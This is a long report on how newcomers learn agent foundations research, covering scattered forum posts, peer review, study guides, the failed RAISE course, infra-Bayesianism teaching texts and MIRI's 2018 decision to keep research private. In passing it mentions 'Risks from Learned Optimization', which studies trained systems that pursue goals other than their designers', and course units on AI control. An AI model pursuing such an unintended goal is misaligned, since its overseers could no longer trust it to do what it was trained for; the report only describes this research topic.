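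Arbital was an attempt to build a successor to Wikipedia. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) explains that by the time the LessWrong team and MIRI rescued its public content, nobody could log in and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The articles had no reading order, and few people had ever read them. The team therefore chose about twenty, paid test readers to comment on the choice, and arranged the articles in sequence as LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The rest of the record needs similar selection, testing and ordering.

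Moving the texts has not always removed the inconsistencies between them. On the old wiki, LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* page presents the theory as a way to treat the agent as part of the world in which it decides. The current page says the theory is for agents whose wishes conflict over time. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a beginner who finds both could reasonably think they describe different theories. The current page also warns that important information is in comments, "often on less relevant posts." The site's page on the whole field, *Agent Foundations*, was still marked as a stub in February 2026, with a list of tagged posts that readers could sort by relevance but no introduction.

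### Research debt and Shah's reply

In a 2017 essay for the online journal *Distill*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter coined the term "research debt" for the work that researchers leave to their readers when they publish results without explaining and organising them properly. Poor explanations, half-digested ideas, awkward notation and the sheer number of papers all add to the debt. Every reader has to repeat explanatory work that one person could have done once. If a hundred newcomers each spend a week working out which post on updateless decision theory corrects which, they spend about two years in total on something one person could have written down in a few days.

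An experienced researcher can help a newcomer find their way through the scattered posts in one conversation. Advice such as "Read the 2010 post before you worry about the 2009 one" is very useful, but it also fits on a web page. People wrote down nearly every correction in the history of updateless decision theory, and newcomers mostly lack reliable pointers from the old text to the new. Newcomers therefore have good reason to want a guide, but the scattered results give little reason to think that only a mentor can provide one.

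Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter summarising new research, disputed part of this account in the discussion of *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*. Chris Leong's post had suggested that general programmes such as the newsletter would naturally focus on machine learning and might be unable to vet MIRI-style work. Shah replied that he had summarised nearly every substantial public piece from MIRI in recent years and thought he had understood them better than most other outsiders who had engaged with them. He said the newsletter contained more machine learning only because people were publishing more of it. He had also offered to help MIRI summarise new work, but stopped reminding the institute of the offer once it began to keep most of its research private.

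This is a good answer to the claim that nobody was digesting MIRI's output, and it suggests that a capable outsider could keep up with the results from public texts. The summaries are less helpful to someone learning decision theory, because "recent years" in January 2022 would not include 2009 or 2010. A summary of each new piece also does not show which older pieces the new one replaces. Leong replied that people interested only in MIRI-style research would still have to pick it out from a great deal of other material.

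### What peer review would have supplied

Leong noted that MIRI-style research also had no equivalent of submitting a paper. Peer review gives an author detailed criticism from experts, and although LessWrong offers feedback on drafts, Leong did not expect it to match a journal's. A published paper also earns its author credit with people outside the field, which matters to anyone who may later need another job. Readers can also take acceptance as a sign that someone competent has checked the work, whereas upvotes on forum posts depend more on how popular or easy to read a post is.

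Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors of Alignment Journal, similarly write in their post *An Alignment Journal* that feedback on forums is "extremely uneven" and often includes no deep expert review except for the most popular work. Dai's 2009 post fared better because it was popular enough for people to argue about it for fifteen years. A similar mistake in a less popular post might still be uncorrected.

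Without a formal signal of quality, people rely on whom they know. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for his research team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that taking someone he already knows is much easier, because he has to vet a stranger. The Alignment Forum also filters by reputation. Authors must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. The lack of peer review therefore does make personal contact more valuable, though more for getting noticed than for learning.

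Researchers who avoid journals complain that review is slow, that reviewers are unpaid, and that some reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT, Transformer reports. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, they also tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. That is a fair reason for the researchers, but newcomers are complaining that they can learn the field only from people already in it.

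The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed "Functional Decision Theory" for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One objection concerns a game with two transparent boxes, in which a predictor rewards people who leave $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares favour leaving it, because people who do so usually end up with a million dollars. Schwarz replies that someone who can see the money in both boxes is certain to be $1,000 better off by taking both, however well other kinds of people tend to do. The same objection applies to paying Omega. He also thought the paper left important parts of the theory unspecified. Newcomers learn a lot from criticism like this, but journals normally keep it confidential, and this report is public only because Schwarz posted it.

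### Journals since 2025

Until recently, researchers who wanted something more formal than a forum post mostly put papers on MIRI's website or on the preprint server arXiv. This gave readers a stable text to cite, but it did not involve review. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes a reviewed journal, attached to a conference, that was meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The journal's first issue had nine papers.

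In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), MacKinlay and Riedel argue that existing venues serve theoretical work badly, partly because they lack suitable reviewers. They plan to publish a reviewer-written guide with each paper, explaining who the paper is for, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. Such a guide would have helped readers of Dai's first post.

*The Alignment Journal* (2026) explicitly includes agent foundations in the journal's scope. The editors also want negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can state, so researchers now have somewhere to record the dead ends that newcomers complain they never hear about. They will consider work that draws existing results together, but not surveys without deep synthesis.

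So far this has changed the prospects for new work much more than the state of existing work. *UDT1.01* came out as a forum post in 2024, as Dai's theory had fifteen years earlier. The new journal normally requires a preprint in a standard repository, so somebody would have to turn the posts and comments on updateless decision theory into a paper before the journal's reviewers could look at it.

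## The missing textbook and the attempts to write courses

A good textbook on agent foundations would put the field's results in order, use one notation and leave out whatever later work had replaced. For most of its history the field had no such book, and some people think one would be premature while researchers still disagree about what belongs in it. Learners instead had study guides, exercises, a video series and, for a while, part of an introductory course on AI safety.

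### Mathematics and results

Newcomers have had the most help with background mathematics. Soares's research guide for MIRI replaced an older course list that had started him on the way to MIRI. Much of the guide is a list of textbooks, often with specific chapters to read, such as eighteen on set theory, four on computability and logic, and five on probability. Soares asks readers not to grind through the list for its own sake, and to skip whatever they already know.

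A MIRI researcher who joined in 2015 later admitted to having read almost none of these books, but believed that Soares had learned from many of them. The researcher thought the list came down to simple advice that anyone who wants a solid understanding of how minds work should learn mathematics, and should aim for breadth and foundations in a field without settled methods. But the researcher thought people who planned to study mathematics for two years and then ask MIRI for a job should talk to someone there first.

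John Wentworth's study guide is far more demanding. It begins with ordinary science and engineering subjects, such as linear algebra, mechanics and differential equations. It then sets out an imaginary degree in alignment and agent foundations, with courses on causality, information theory, economics, biology and control theory. Wentworth covered most of this in five or six years, from high school to the end of college. He doubted that anyone could cut more than a year or two from that time without better study materials, and he had found such materials very slow to write.

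The two guides also differ about which mathematics is worth learning. Soares suggests type theory and category theory as useful extras. Wentworth wants students to be able to model any real system they come across, and warns that a lot of high-level mathematics seems very general but is rarely useful. He observes that alignment researchers give very different advice about how to enter the field, and that they usually recommend the route they took. A beginner can probably succeed by either route, but anyone writing a textbook would have to choose one.

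*Fixed Points* contains about thirty exercises, in three sets, that Scott Garrabrant wrote to go with his advice about fixed point theorems. The topological set deals with continuous functions, and the simplest theorem of this kind takes a few lines to prove. Suppose that *f* is continuous and maps every number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Then *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1, so *f*(*x*) − *x* is zero or more at one end and zero or less at the other. A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so *f*(*x*) = *x* somewhere. Logical induction uses the same kind of argument to find prices at which the market balances.

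Garrabrant said that the mathematics went little deeper than a first course in each subject, and that the exercises had no direct connection to AI safety. A discussion and four pieces of research that use fixed points follow the exercises. When he announced the exercises, someone asked how long a decent programmer studying two hours a day would need to get from basic algebra to a technical MIRI paper. Another commenter said they had been in much the same position at the start of that year and could now work through logical induction. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that a determined learner can pick up the mathematics fairly quickly.

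MIRI's guide is also the closest thing to an overview of the field's results. It lists papers by topic in a recommended order, which one reader who had previously gotten lost in MIRI's research welcomed. It gives some of the references that readers of forum posts lack. For example, Soares notes that "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" contains nearly everything in the early posts on updateless decision theory.

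MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015. The text on logical uncertainty still says that no formal theory of the subject exists, and its reading list leaves out "Logical Induction", the 2016 MIRI paper that contains the best-known result on the topic. In June 2022 MIRI added a note that recommends other starting points and refers people with further questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at a different organisation, Redwood Research.

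### Reasons and the choice of problems

Learners have had less help understanding why the results matter. Soares warns in his guide that most of the further technical reports on Vingean reflection do not explain their motivations well. Since March 2019 MIRI has recommended the post series "Embedded Agency" as the introduction to its agent foundations research. Wentworth called the series the best statement he knew of the problems, though he would have weighted them differently.

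He said this in reply to an undergraduate who wanted a first sense of what the mathematics of agency was like. Wentworth did not think anybody had a good answer. He suggested starting with a question: given a complete low-level description of an *E. coli* bacterium, with all its chemical reactions and concentrations, how would you calculate what it believes about the world and what it prefers? Another commenter told the student that the mathematics of agency was not yet an identifiable field, let alone one mature enough to teach.

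People had noticed the same gap in 2018, when a project called RAISE released a course module on the mathematics behind agent foundations. A commenter said there were already plenty of resources on logic, computability and provability, but not much on how to combine those subjects into agent foundations. The commenter thought the hard part, both there and in machine learning safety research, was figuring out the right question to ask, and that no good resource taught this. RAISE did not seem to the commenter to be trying to teach it either. Someone in the same discussion guessed that an undergraduate degree in mathematics might be enough background, and that a graduate degree was useful mainly as training in how to do research.

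Of the four things a learner needs, choosing problems is the only one that none of the guides or exercises really teaches. Wentworth's guide comes closest. He advises students to keep ten or twenty hard problems in mind and to try every new tool on one of them. This is good practice in carrying ideas from one field to another. But a student who spends a month applying control theory to the bacterium and gets nowhere can't easily tell whether the idea was bad, the problem was too hard, or another week would have been enough. Textbook exercises avoid this difficulty because someone has already chosen problems that a student can solve, so they give no practice in choosing.

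### RAISE

The most ambitious attempt at a course was RAISE, which was meant to be taught online and award diplomas. A bachelor's student in the Netherlands started it after noticing how many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a good education in it. According to the founder's *RAISE post-mortem*, more than 80 people volunteered to create the content, but most did not show up consistently, and the project gradually began paying people instead.

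In the spring of 2018 the RAISE team learned that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built a course on the prerequisites in 2015 and abandoned it. The two agreed to work with RAISE and brought at least twenty weeks of material on logic, set theory, probability and computability. Each module directed students to parts of existing textbooks and ended with exercises to check their understanding. The team hoped to teach 80% of the relevant concepts in a bachelor's degree with 20% of the material. They told students that the complete track should prepare them to understand most work in AI safety.

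One of the people developing the track compared learning agent foundations to being given a map of a mountain range and told to get to the top. RAISE wanted to mark out the easiest trails for people with different backgrounds. When someone asked whether the material was specific to MIRI, the same person said it leaned that way because their own training was purely in the foundations of mathematics. So RAISE began with agent foundations partly because of who was available.

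RAISE's first proper lessons covered subjects other than agent foundations. *RAISE is launching their MVP* announced two tracks, each taking students about a day a week. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest usable version of a product.) One track ran for about ten weeks and covered inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from how they behave. The team had distilled its lessons from research papers. The other took four weeks and covered iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems in stages, with each version helping people to supervise the next. For agent foundations, RAISE was still publishing guides to textbooks on the prerequisites.

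RAISE never had more than two months' funding in hand, and at first it could pay only about one full-time worker a fairly low wage. The founder spent so much time on overheads that little was left for reviewing the lessons. After about a year the team moved into the EA Hotel, which gave free housing to people working on such projects. It grew to about four full-time staff and then produced material much faster. But a major AI safety research organisation decided not to continue its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, turned down an application. RAISE closed in June 2019 after about two years' work.

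The funders told the founder that they strongly agreed with the vision, but that the core product was not coming together well enough to justify more work. An insider added that AI safety needed better research more than additional research, and that making research-level understanding easier to reach would not help with that. By then the founder had run out of money, was tired, and thought RAISE was less important than it had once seemed. The founder later regretted starting without committed co-founders, connections to funders or much technical understanding of the subject.

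RAISE tested its course in April 2019 and did not get a positive result. The study had few participants, whose scores varied widely, and the team tested their knowledge only after the lessons, so it could not measure how much anyone had improved. The team blamed the study's design, and said that a funder's one-month deadline had made a test beforehand nearly impossible. Someone later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that RAISE shut down because its own study had shown no significant improvement, which is only partly right. The result may have influenced the funders, but the founder's account of the closure does not mention the study.

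Before giving up, the RAISE team planned to stop developing the course and advise the field on how to train researchers. A grant-maker who had spoken with them replied that this might be worse than the original plan. One of the grant-maker's biggest concerns had been that RAISE was telling people what to learn before it understood the problems itself.

Outsiders had similar doubts. One thought that the team's lack of research experience had led it to teach the obvious things instead of the useful ones. Rohin Shah liked the aim of getting newcomers up to speed but saw less value in courses on the mathematics, since such courses already existed. He considered mathematical thinking, such as being able to prove Pythagoras's theorem, extremely useful, but mathematical knowledge, such as being able to state the theorem, mostly not, even for MIRI-style research, where knowledge mattered somewhat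 more.

Another sceptic objected to the whole idea of a course, arguing that the most valuable contributions would come from people who asked questions nobody had thought of, a skill that is hard to teach. In the sceptic's view, a course that produced more people like the typical MIRI researcher would bring only minor benefits, because MIRI needed unusually good researchers. If this is right, a more experienced team would have had the same problem. But RAISE's failure is poor evidence for this view, because RAISE never got as far as teaching agent foundations.

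In November 2021 the founder added a note comparing RAISE with a new and apparently successful course from Cambridge, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Its organisers had used existing texts, which made the course far easier to produce, and the founder was perplexed that nobody at RAISE had thought of this. RAISE had in fact reused a good deal, including the textbooks for its prerequisites and Christiano's posts for one of its two tracks. Reuse also works only if a suitable text already exists, and not much had been written on how logic and computability combine into agent foundations.

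### How an introductory course dropped the subject

The Cambridge course grew out of a reading group on AI safety papers. Newcomers kept leaving because they could not follow the discussion, and experienced members were tired of explaining the same ideas. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, helped write a curriculum that would prepare people to join the group. When the organisers opened the second round to anyone online, 230 people applied. This work led to an organisation called BlueDot Impact, which went on to run the course.

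Agent foundations was in the curriculum from early on but never took up much of it. In one early version it shared the seventh week with AI governance and careers. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* records that by early 2023 governance was the default for that week and agent foundations was an alternative, with about 100 minutes of material. BlueDot Impact's outline for the 2023 course still included a unit on agent foundations, but BlueDot then removed the subject.

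BlueDot's reports on its 2024 courses explain many other changes but not the removal of the agent foundations unit. The fullest explanation comes from someone who was thinking of starting a course on conceptual alignment research, partly because the unit had gone, but who still called the removal quite reasonable. This person argued that slow theoretical work is less useful if advanced AI arrives soon. They also argued that most people taking an introductory course would not gain much from a week on agent foundations so early, and that many would wonder why they had been taught it.

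Other topics also competed for course time. When BlueDot Impact (2024) added a session in June of that year, it chose adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist deliberate attacks), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from them) and control (limiting the damage if they turn out not to be aligned). It explained that robustness and unlearning were active research areas in which participants had expressed interest.

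Eight weeks of part-time study cannot cover everything, so BlueDot Impact published a short guide to some of the areas its October 2024 course left out. Few students follow up such suggestions. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that the optional readings rarely attracted more than 20 participants each, although almost three-quarters of participants attended the last taught session. He concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core readings. If a course like this drops a subject from its core, most students will probably not encounter it there.

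Ngo also compiled Alignment 201, a follow-up curriculum for more advanced students, in which agent foundations was one of several tracks for weeks six and seven. He intended it mainly for people reading on their own, and warned them not to assume that researchers agreed about which directions were useful.

The person who wanted to start a new course planned to teach judgement as well as content, with one session each week on the readings and another in which students tried out their own opinions on the group. A course designer who had worked on the Cambridge programme liked the experiment, but had found that open discussion sometimes achieves little and suggested giving students specific questions. The designer also advised interviewing three to five experts for half an hour each about which parts of agent foundations matter most, which would take each expert far less time than mentoring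 even one student.

### From forum posts to a course text

People have spent years turning difficult posts on infra-Bayesianism into something a newcomer can study. Infra-Bayesianism, part of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, is a theory of how to learn and make decisions under deep uncertainty. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor and Kosoy, starts from a weakness in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner divides its confidence among a set of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees that it will learn assume that one of them describes the world exactly. An agent that is part of the world cannot rely on that assumption, because the world is more complicated than anything the agent can compute.

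Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor therefore allow a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a stream is 0 and leave the other digits open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by how it would do under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the best worst case.

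One of their examples shows why the theory soon becomes more complicated. You see the result of a fair coin toss and call "heads" or "tails". One of two sets of rules applies, but you have no idea which. Under the copy rules, you get 1 point for naming the side that came up and nothing otherwise. Under the reverse rules, you get half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever you call. If it lands heads, you get 1 point for calling "tails" and nothing for calling "heads".

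Calling "tails" when the coin lands tails can only help, so you only need to decide what to call when it lands heads. If you always call "tails", you can expect 0.5 points under the copy rules and 0.75 under the reverse rules. If you always name the true side, you can expect 1 point under the copy rules and 0.25 under the reverse rules. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.25, so always calling "tails" is the better plan.

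Suppose the coin has landed heads. Either call earns 1 point under one set of rules and nothing under the other, so the worst cases are equal and the reason for the plan seems to have disappeared. To stick to the plan, you have to keep counting what you would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which was worth 0.5 points under the copy rules and 0.25 under the reverse rules. Diffractor and Kosoy build this extra amount into the theory's basic objects, which are therefore more complicated than sets of probability distributions.

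The rest of the sequence keeps adding new concepts in the same way. Its authors warned that nobody could read it in one sitting, and arranged a group reading where people could ask questions. Diffractor later thought that much of it could be explained better from scratch, and began a "living textbook" that would change as the theory did. Someone compiling a curriculum asked whether there was a public version or a more formal write-up, saying that many people would appreciate something more polished. Diffractor recommended a set of exercises instead, but had not yet released them. Their difficulty was uneven, and few people had worked through enough of them to give useful feedback.

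*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), published in September 2022, offered exercises to readers who wanted to learn the theory well enough to develop their own proofs. The same month, participants in a summer research fellowship, mentored by Diffractor, released a series of videos for beginners. They thought the exercises could feel like a big abstract problem set without some idea of how the theory might help with alignment. The first four videos cover preliminary topics, and Kosoy checked the later ones for accuracy. To show the theory in use, they included a video on Kosoy's latest proposal for aligning an AI system, though they expected parts of the video to be out of date by the time people watched it.

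The makers had spent about 400 hours between them learning infra-Bayesianism, mostly by working on the exercises, and then about 320 hours on the videos. One of the two people who developed the theory was mentoring them, so a mentor evidently does not make this material quick to learn. Their work should save time for later learners, with or without a mentor.

Diffractor and Kosoy no longer recommend their original sequence as an introduction. It contains some results not available elsewhere, but its notation is obsolete and they did not design it for teaching. They send newcomers to Brittany Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). Gelb begins with the reasons for the theory, then teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards, before generalising it. The third part deals only with sets of probability distributions, so students can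 learn the main ideas without the extra amounts in the coin example. The fourth extends a standard model of step-by-step decisions to cases where the agent knows only a range of probabilities for what happens next, and includes an algorithm for finding the best policy.

The last part introduces the more general objects and applies them to puzzles from decision theory, including counterfactual mugging, in which the agent must decide whether to pay Omega $100. Gelb assumes the agent faces each puzzle repeatedly and can learn from it, and shows that the theory gives the best policy in cases where causal and evidential decision theory fail. A student can now learn this programme's motivation, basic theory and some of its main results from one ordered text, although the text does not cover the rest of agent foundations.

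## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most research private

People who write textbooks and courses can use only what researchers release, and since late 2018 MIRI has released much less research on agents. On 22 November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares, who wrote the announcement with other MIRI staff, acknowledged that the policy might disappoint many people interested in AI safety.

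### Software and mathematics

MIRI announced the policy alongside a new line of research that it had begun in 2017. Developers make most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers slightly so that it makes fewer errors. This can produce a capable system that nobody understands. MIRI wanted a different basis for building powerful AI that would let designers see how a system was reasoning and aim it at a chosen task. Its researchers tested their intuitions by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares did not expect the results to be usable soon for tasks such as classifying pictures of cats, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in them.

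Agent foundations research continued alongside the new work. Soares thought that both addressed the same confusions from different angles, and told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. MIRI had only known how to speed up its older research with the help of an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new software.

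According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), most of its research outside the software work was also nondisclosed by default. MIRI still released some agent foundations work, but warned that what it published was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. A newcomer who read everything MIRI published after 2018 could therefore still have a poor idea of what its researchers were working on.

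### The reasons

Soares gave five reasons for the policy. He said he was trying to convey what he believed, not to give an argument that would bring any rational person to the same decision.

The simplest reason for the decision was urgency. MIRI thought that advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe and didn't know how long it had to prevent one. It expected to reach the important insights sooner if researchers spent their time doing research rather than explaining and justifying it.

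Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared these ideas to Faraday's notes, which most scientists could skip and wait for Maxwell's equations, and he thought most AI researchers could likewise wait until MIRI's ideas were simpler. People who had read MIRI's papers kept misunderstanding its motives, so he concluded that they weren't getting much out of the papers.

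The comparison also supports the opposite policy. By Soares's account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private until he could simplify them himself, the average physicist would have lost little, but Maxwell would have had nothing to work from. Soares did allow for a few such readers, since he was willing to share unfinished work with a trustworthy project that wanted it and invited outside researchers with similar interests to get in touch or consider joining.

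His third reason was focus. Early work in a science has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating new ideas into the language others used. Soares wrote that people don't realise how much effort they spend on how their work will look until they go into a closed room and promise not to share what they discuss. He did not consider focus a major reason on its own. But it led MIRI to encourage its researchers to treat explanation as a secondary priority even in work meant for the public, so the change also affected what outsiders could still read.

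Soares also feared that MIRI's ideas might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, the computer can work out that its square root lies between 2 and 3. This keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make calculations any faster, so an idea like it would be safe to publish. An idea like probability theory might not be safe to publish, because the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find, and he was prepared for very long delays while MIRI worked this out.

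He admitted that this danger matters less if advanced AI is close, since nobody would have time to turn MIRI's theories into more capable systems. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was very close.

The last reason came from the same fear. Researchers who worried that an idea might be dangerous were reluctant to think it through. If nothing would be shared outside MIRI without a separate decision, they could develop the idea first and assess the danger later. Soares reported that people at closed retreats said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. This is weak evidence of better research, because the people judging the effect had enjoyed the retreats. In the discussion of Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a commenter described a similar problem in biosecurity, saying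 that people who work in the field also avoid talking in public about how to prevent the things they fear, in case they give someone ideas. The commenter added that separating what they think about from what they discuss has a real drawback.

### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and judge new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It also expected to get less scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, and to do less to speed up their work. Donors would have less to go on when deciding whether to support it, and secrecy would create social difficulties and extra administration.

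Of the drawbacks to keeping research private, MIRI promised to work hard only on the harm to recruitment, some of which it hoped to offset, partly through workshops and internships. Soares wasn't very worried about the loss to outside researchers. He expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full but still predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall.

Anyone who wanted to know more about the private work had to email the staff, talk to someone at the institute or apply for a job. To work on the projects MIRI found most exciting, they also had to live in or near Berkeley. The strongest version of the complaint was therefore true of this part of MIRI's research, since nobody could learn it without personal contact. But that was because MIRI restricted access, so we can't infer from it whether a good reader could have learned the same material from a written version.

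MIRI's accounts show little sign of the expected trouble with donors. Its budget was $2.1 million in 2017, and it spent about $7.7 million in 2020. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and held no formal fundraiser. It might have raised more by publishing, but its largest supporters evidently did not need to see most of the research.

### Public research before and after

MIRI's list of publications gives a rough measure of how much it released. The table below leaves out books and counts each article once, in the year MIRI lists it, even if a journal printed a version later. MIRI groups 2020 and 2021 under one heading, so the table splits those articles by the date in each entry. An article counts as agent foundations if it is mainly theory about how agents reason, decide, or acquire and keep their goals. The other articles cover topics such as forecasting, history, ethics,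 psychology and machine learning.

| Year | All articles | Agent foundations | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| 2015 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 2016 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIRI listed 39 articles on agent foundations in the four years to 2017 and seven in the next six years, a fall from almost ten a year to about one. Some of the classifications are debatable. A stricter rule might exclude articles on inferring human preferences and on systems that learn, but the fall would then be steeper, because the rule would remove three of the seven later articles and a much smaller share of the earlier ones.

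The policy can't explain the whole fall. The total had already dropped to seven in 2017, and most of 2018 had passed before the announcement. By then MIRI was putting much of its effort into the software, and Soares said he no longer spent much time writing papers. MIRI had also been cautious for years. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it in 2016.

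The list also leaves out forum posts, which made up most of MIRI's public research by 2018. MIRI's review of that year names about thirty posts and papers, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which programs must give up some utility to examine each other, and a result by Sam Eisenstat on how agents that use logical induction can trust their successors. MIRI had mostly stopped writing papers, so the publication list alone makes it look as if MIRI had nearly stopped publishing.

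The same review makes a rare comparison between public progress and a forecast. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI's published research would show in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
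| How an agent can trust a successor or helper | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep an agent's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI said that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions, and that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. That may be right, but outsiders could not tell how much of the apparent shortfall was due to unpublished work rather than a lack of progress.

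### The main public results

Some of the field's best-known work appeared after the announcement. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with a MIRI intern and three outside collaborators, considers what happens when training produces a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one its designers trained it for. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control.

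MIRI singled out Kosoy and Diffractor's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames as its most interesting public research of 2020. The usual model of an agent starts with a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, and a fixed channel through which they affect each other. Garrabrant instead lets the boundary depend on how someone chooses to divide up the situation. For example, one person might treat a driver as the agent and the car as part of the environment, while another treats the driver and car together as a single agent. Garrabrant wanted a framework that could handle both descriptions and show how an agent relates to the smaller agents inside it. His 2021 paper "Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets" is about how to infer the order of events from how they depend on one another.

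The count is crude, since MIRI's publication list omits infra-Bayesianism. MIRI also published a lot of discussion that year, including several posts in which Abram Demski tried to explain a change in how the field thought about probability and preferences. Demski worried that readers might take one of these posts as only an explanation of logical induction and miss the broader change it was meant to convey.

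### What outsiders could not find out

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the private software research but said the concrete results were disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research or turned to something else.

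Soares did not know whether the work had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. Anyone who wanted to try again would need to know, since a better team might succeed if the problem was MIRI's execution, but should avoid the theory if it was wrong. Outsiders could not investigate, because MIRI had told them little beyond its aim of finding a new basis for building AI without relying on gradient descent.

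MIRI's policy of keeping most research private is the critics' best argument. One of them complained in 2022 that people who cannot see what MIRI tried will either repeat its mistakes or take its conclusions on trust. Others foresaw the problem when MIRI announced the policy. A doctoral student planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew, but understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might do good.

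Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that MIRI had forgotten about trainees. Many of the people who would make the important discoveries were probably not researchers yet, and would be reading MIRI's work to see whether they could do it. If they later joined, they would already have spent years thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested that once MIRI was confident an idea was safe, it should put even rough notes online, because dedicated people would still read them. This would have taken MIRI much less time than writing papers, which weakens the argument that it had to choose between research and explanation.

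Ben Pace defended the policy in the same discussion, though he granted much of the criticism. He thought it was a very bad way to build a field, but quite sensible for an institute that had decided to do only research. He was impressed by the argument about focus, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on what he gained from three years of working alone. Grothendieck perhaps better illustrates the value of solitude than of secrecy, since other mathematicians could later read his work.

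Someone else noted that independent teams can catch each other's errors. NASA has had three teams write the same software separately and then used a majority vote, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. MIRI's silence may therefore have helped outsiders somewhat by letting them develop their own approaches without copying MIRI's. But NASA compares the results at the end, and nobody outside MIRI could compare their work with MIRI's unpublished research.

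The tiling problem, one of the oldest in agent foundations, shows how this looked to a reader. The problem is to determine when an agent that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. In the 2018 announcement, Soares said that while working mainly on the new research he had stumbled on a solution to the original version, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI's review of 2018 still described the paper as forthcoming, but it has never appeared on the publication list. Eisenstat's 2018 result concerns a different version, so a newcomer to tiling can learn that MIRI's former director once believed he had solved the original version, but not what his solution was.

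MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the software research either. In 2022 it began to share more of its thinking about strategy, including a document Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 about what a responsible AI project would need. In late 2025 a MIRI employee, speaking personally, said the private research had been the right bet at the time but had led to essentially nothing. If so, MIRI may have few successes left to release. A plain description of the failures would still help, and the fear of advancing AI capabilities is a weaker reason to withhold an approach that didn't work.

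### Whether the policy caused the complaint

People were complaining before MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. In 2017, after years of conversations with its researchers, Daniel Dewey still found it hard to get a clear case for the work. The readers whose misunderstandings discouraged Soares had been reading published papers. In a note to the announcement, Soares wrote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why, so the inconvenience to outsiders might be nothing new. Under the new policy, though, MIRI would no longer treat explaining itself as a priority.

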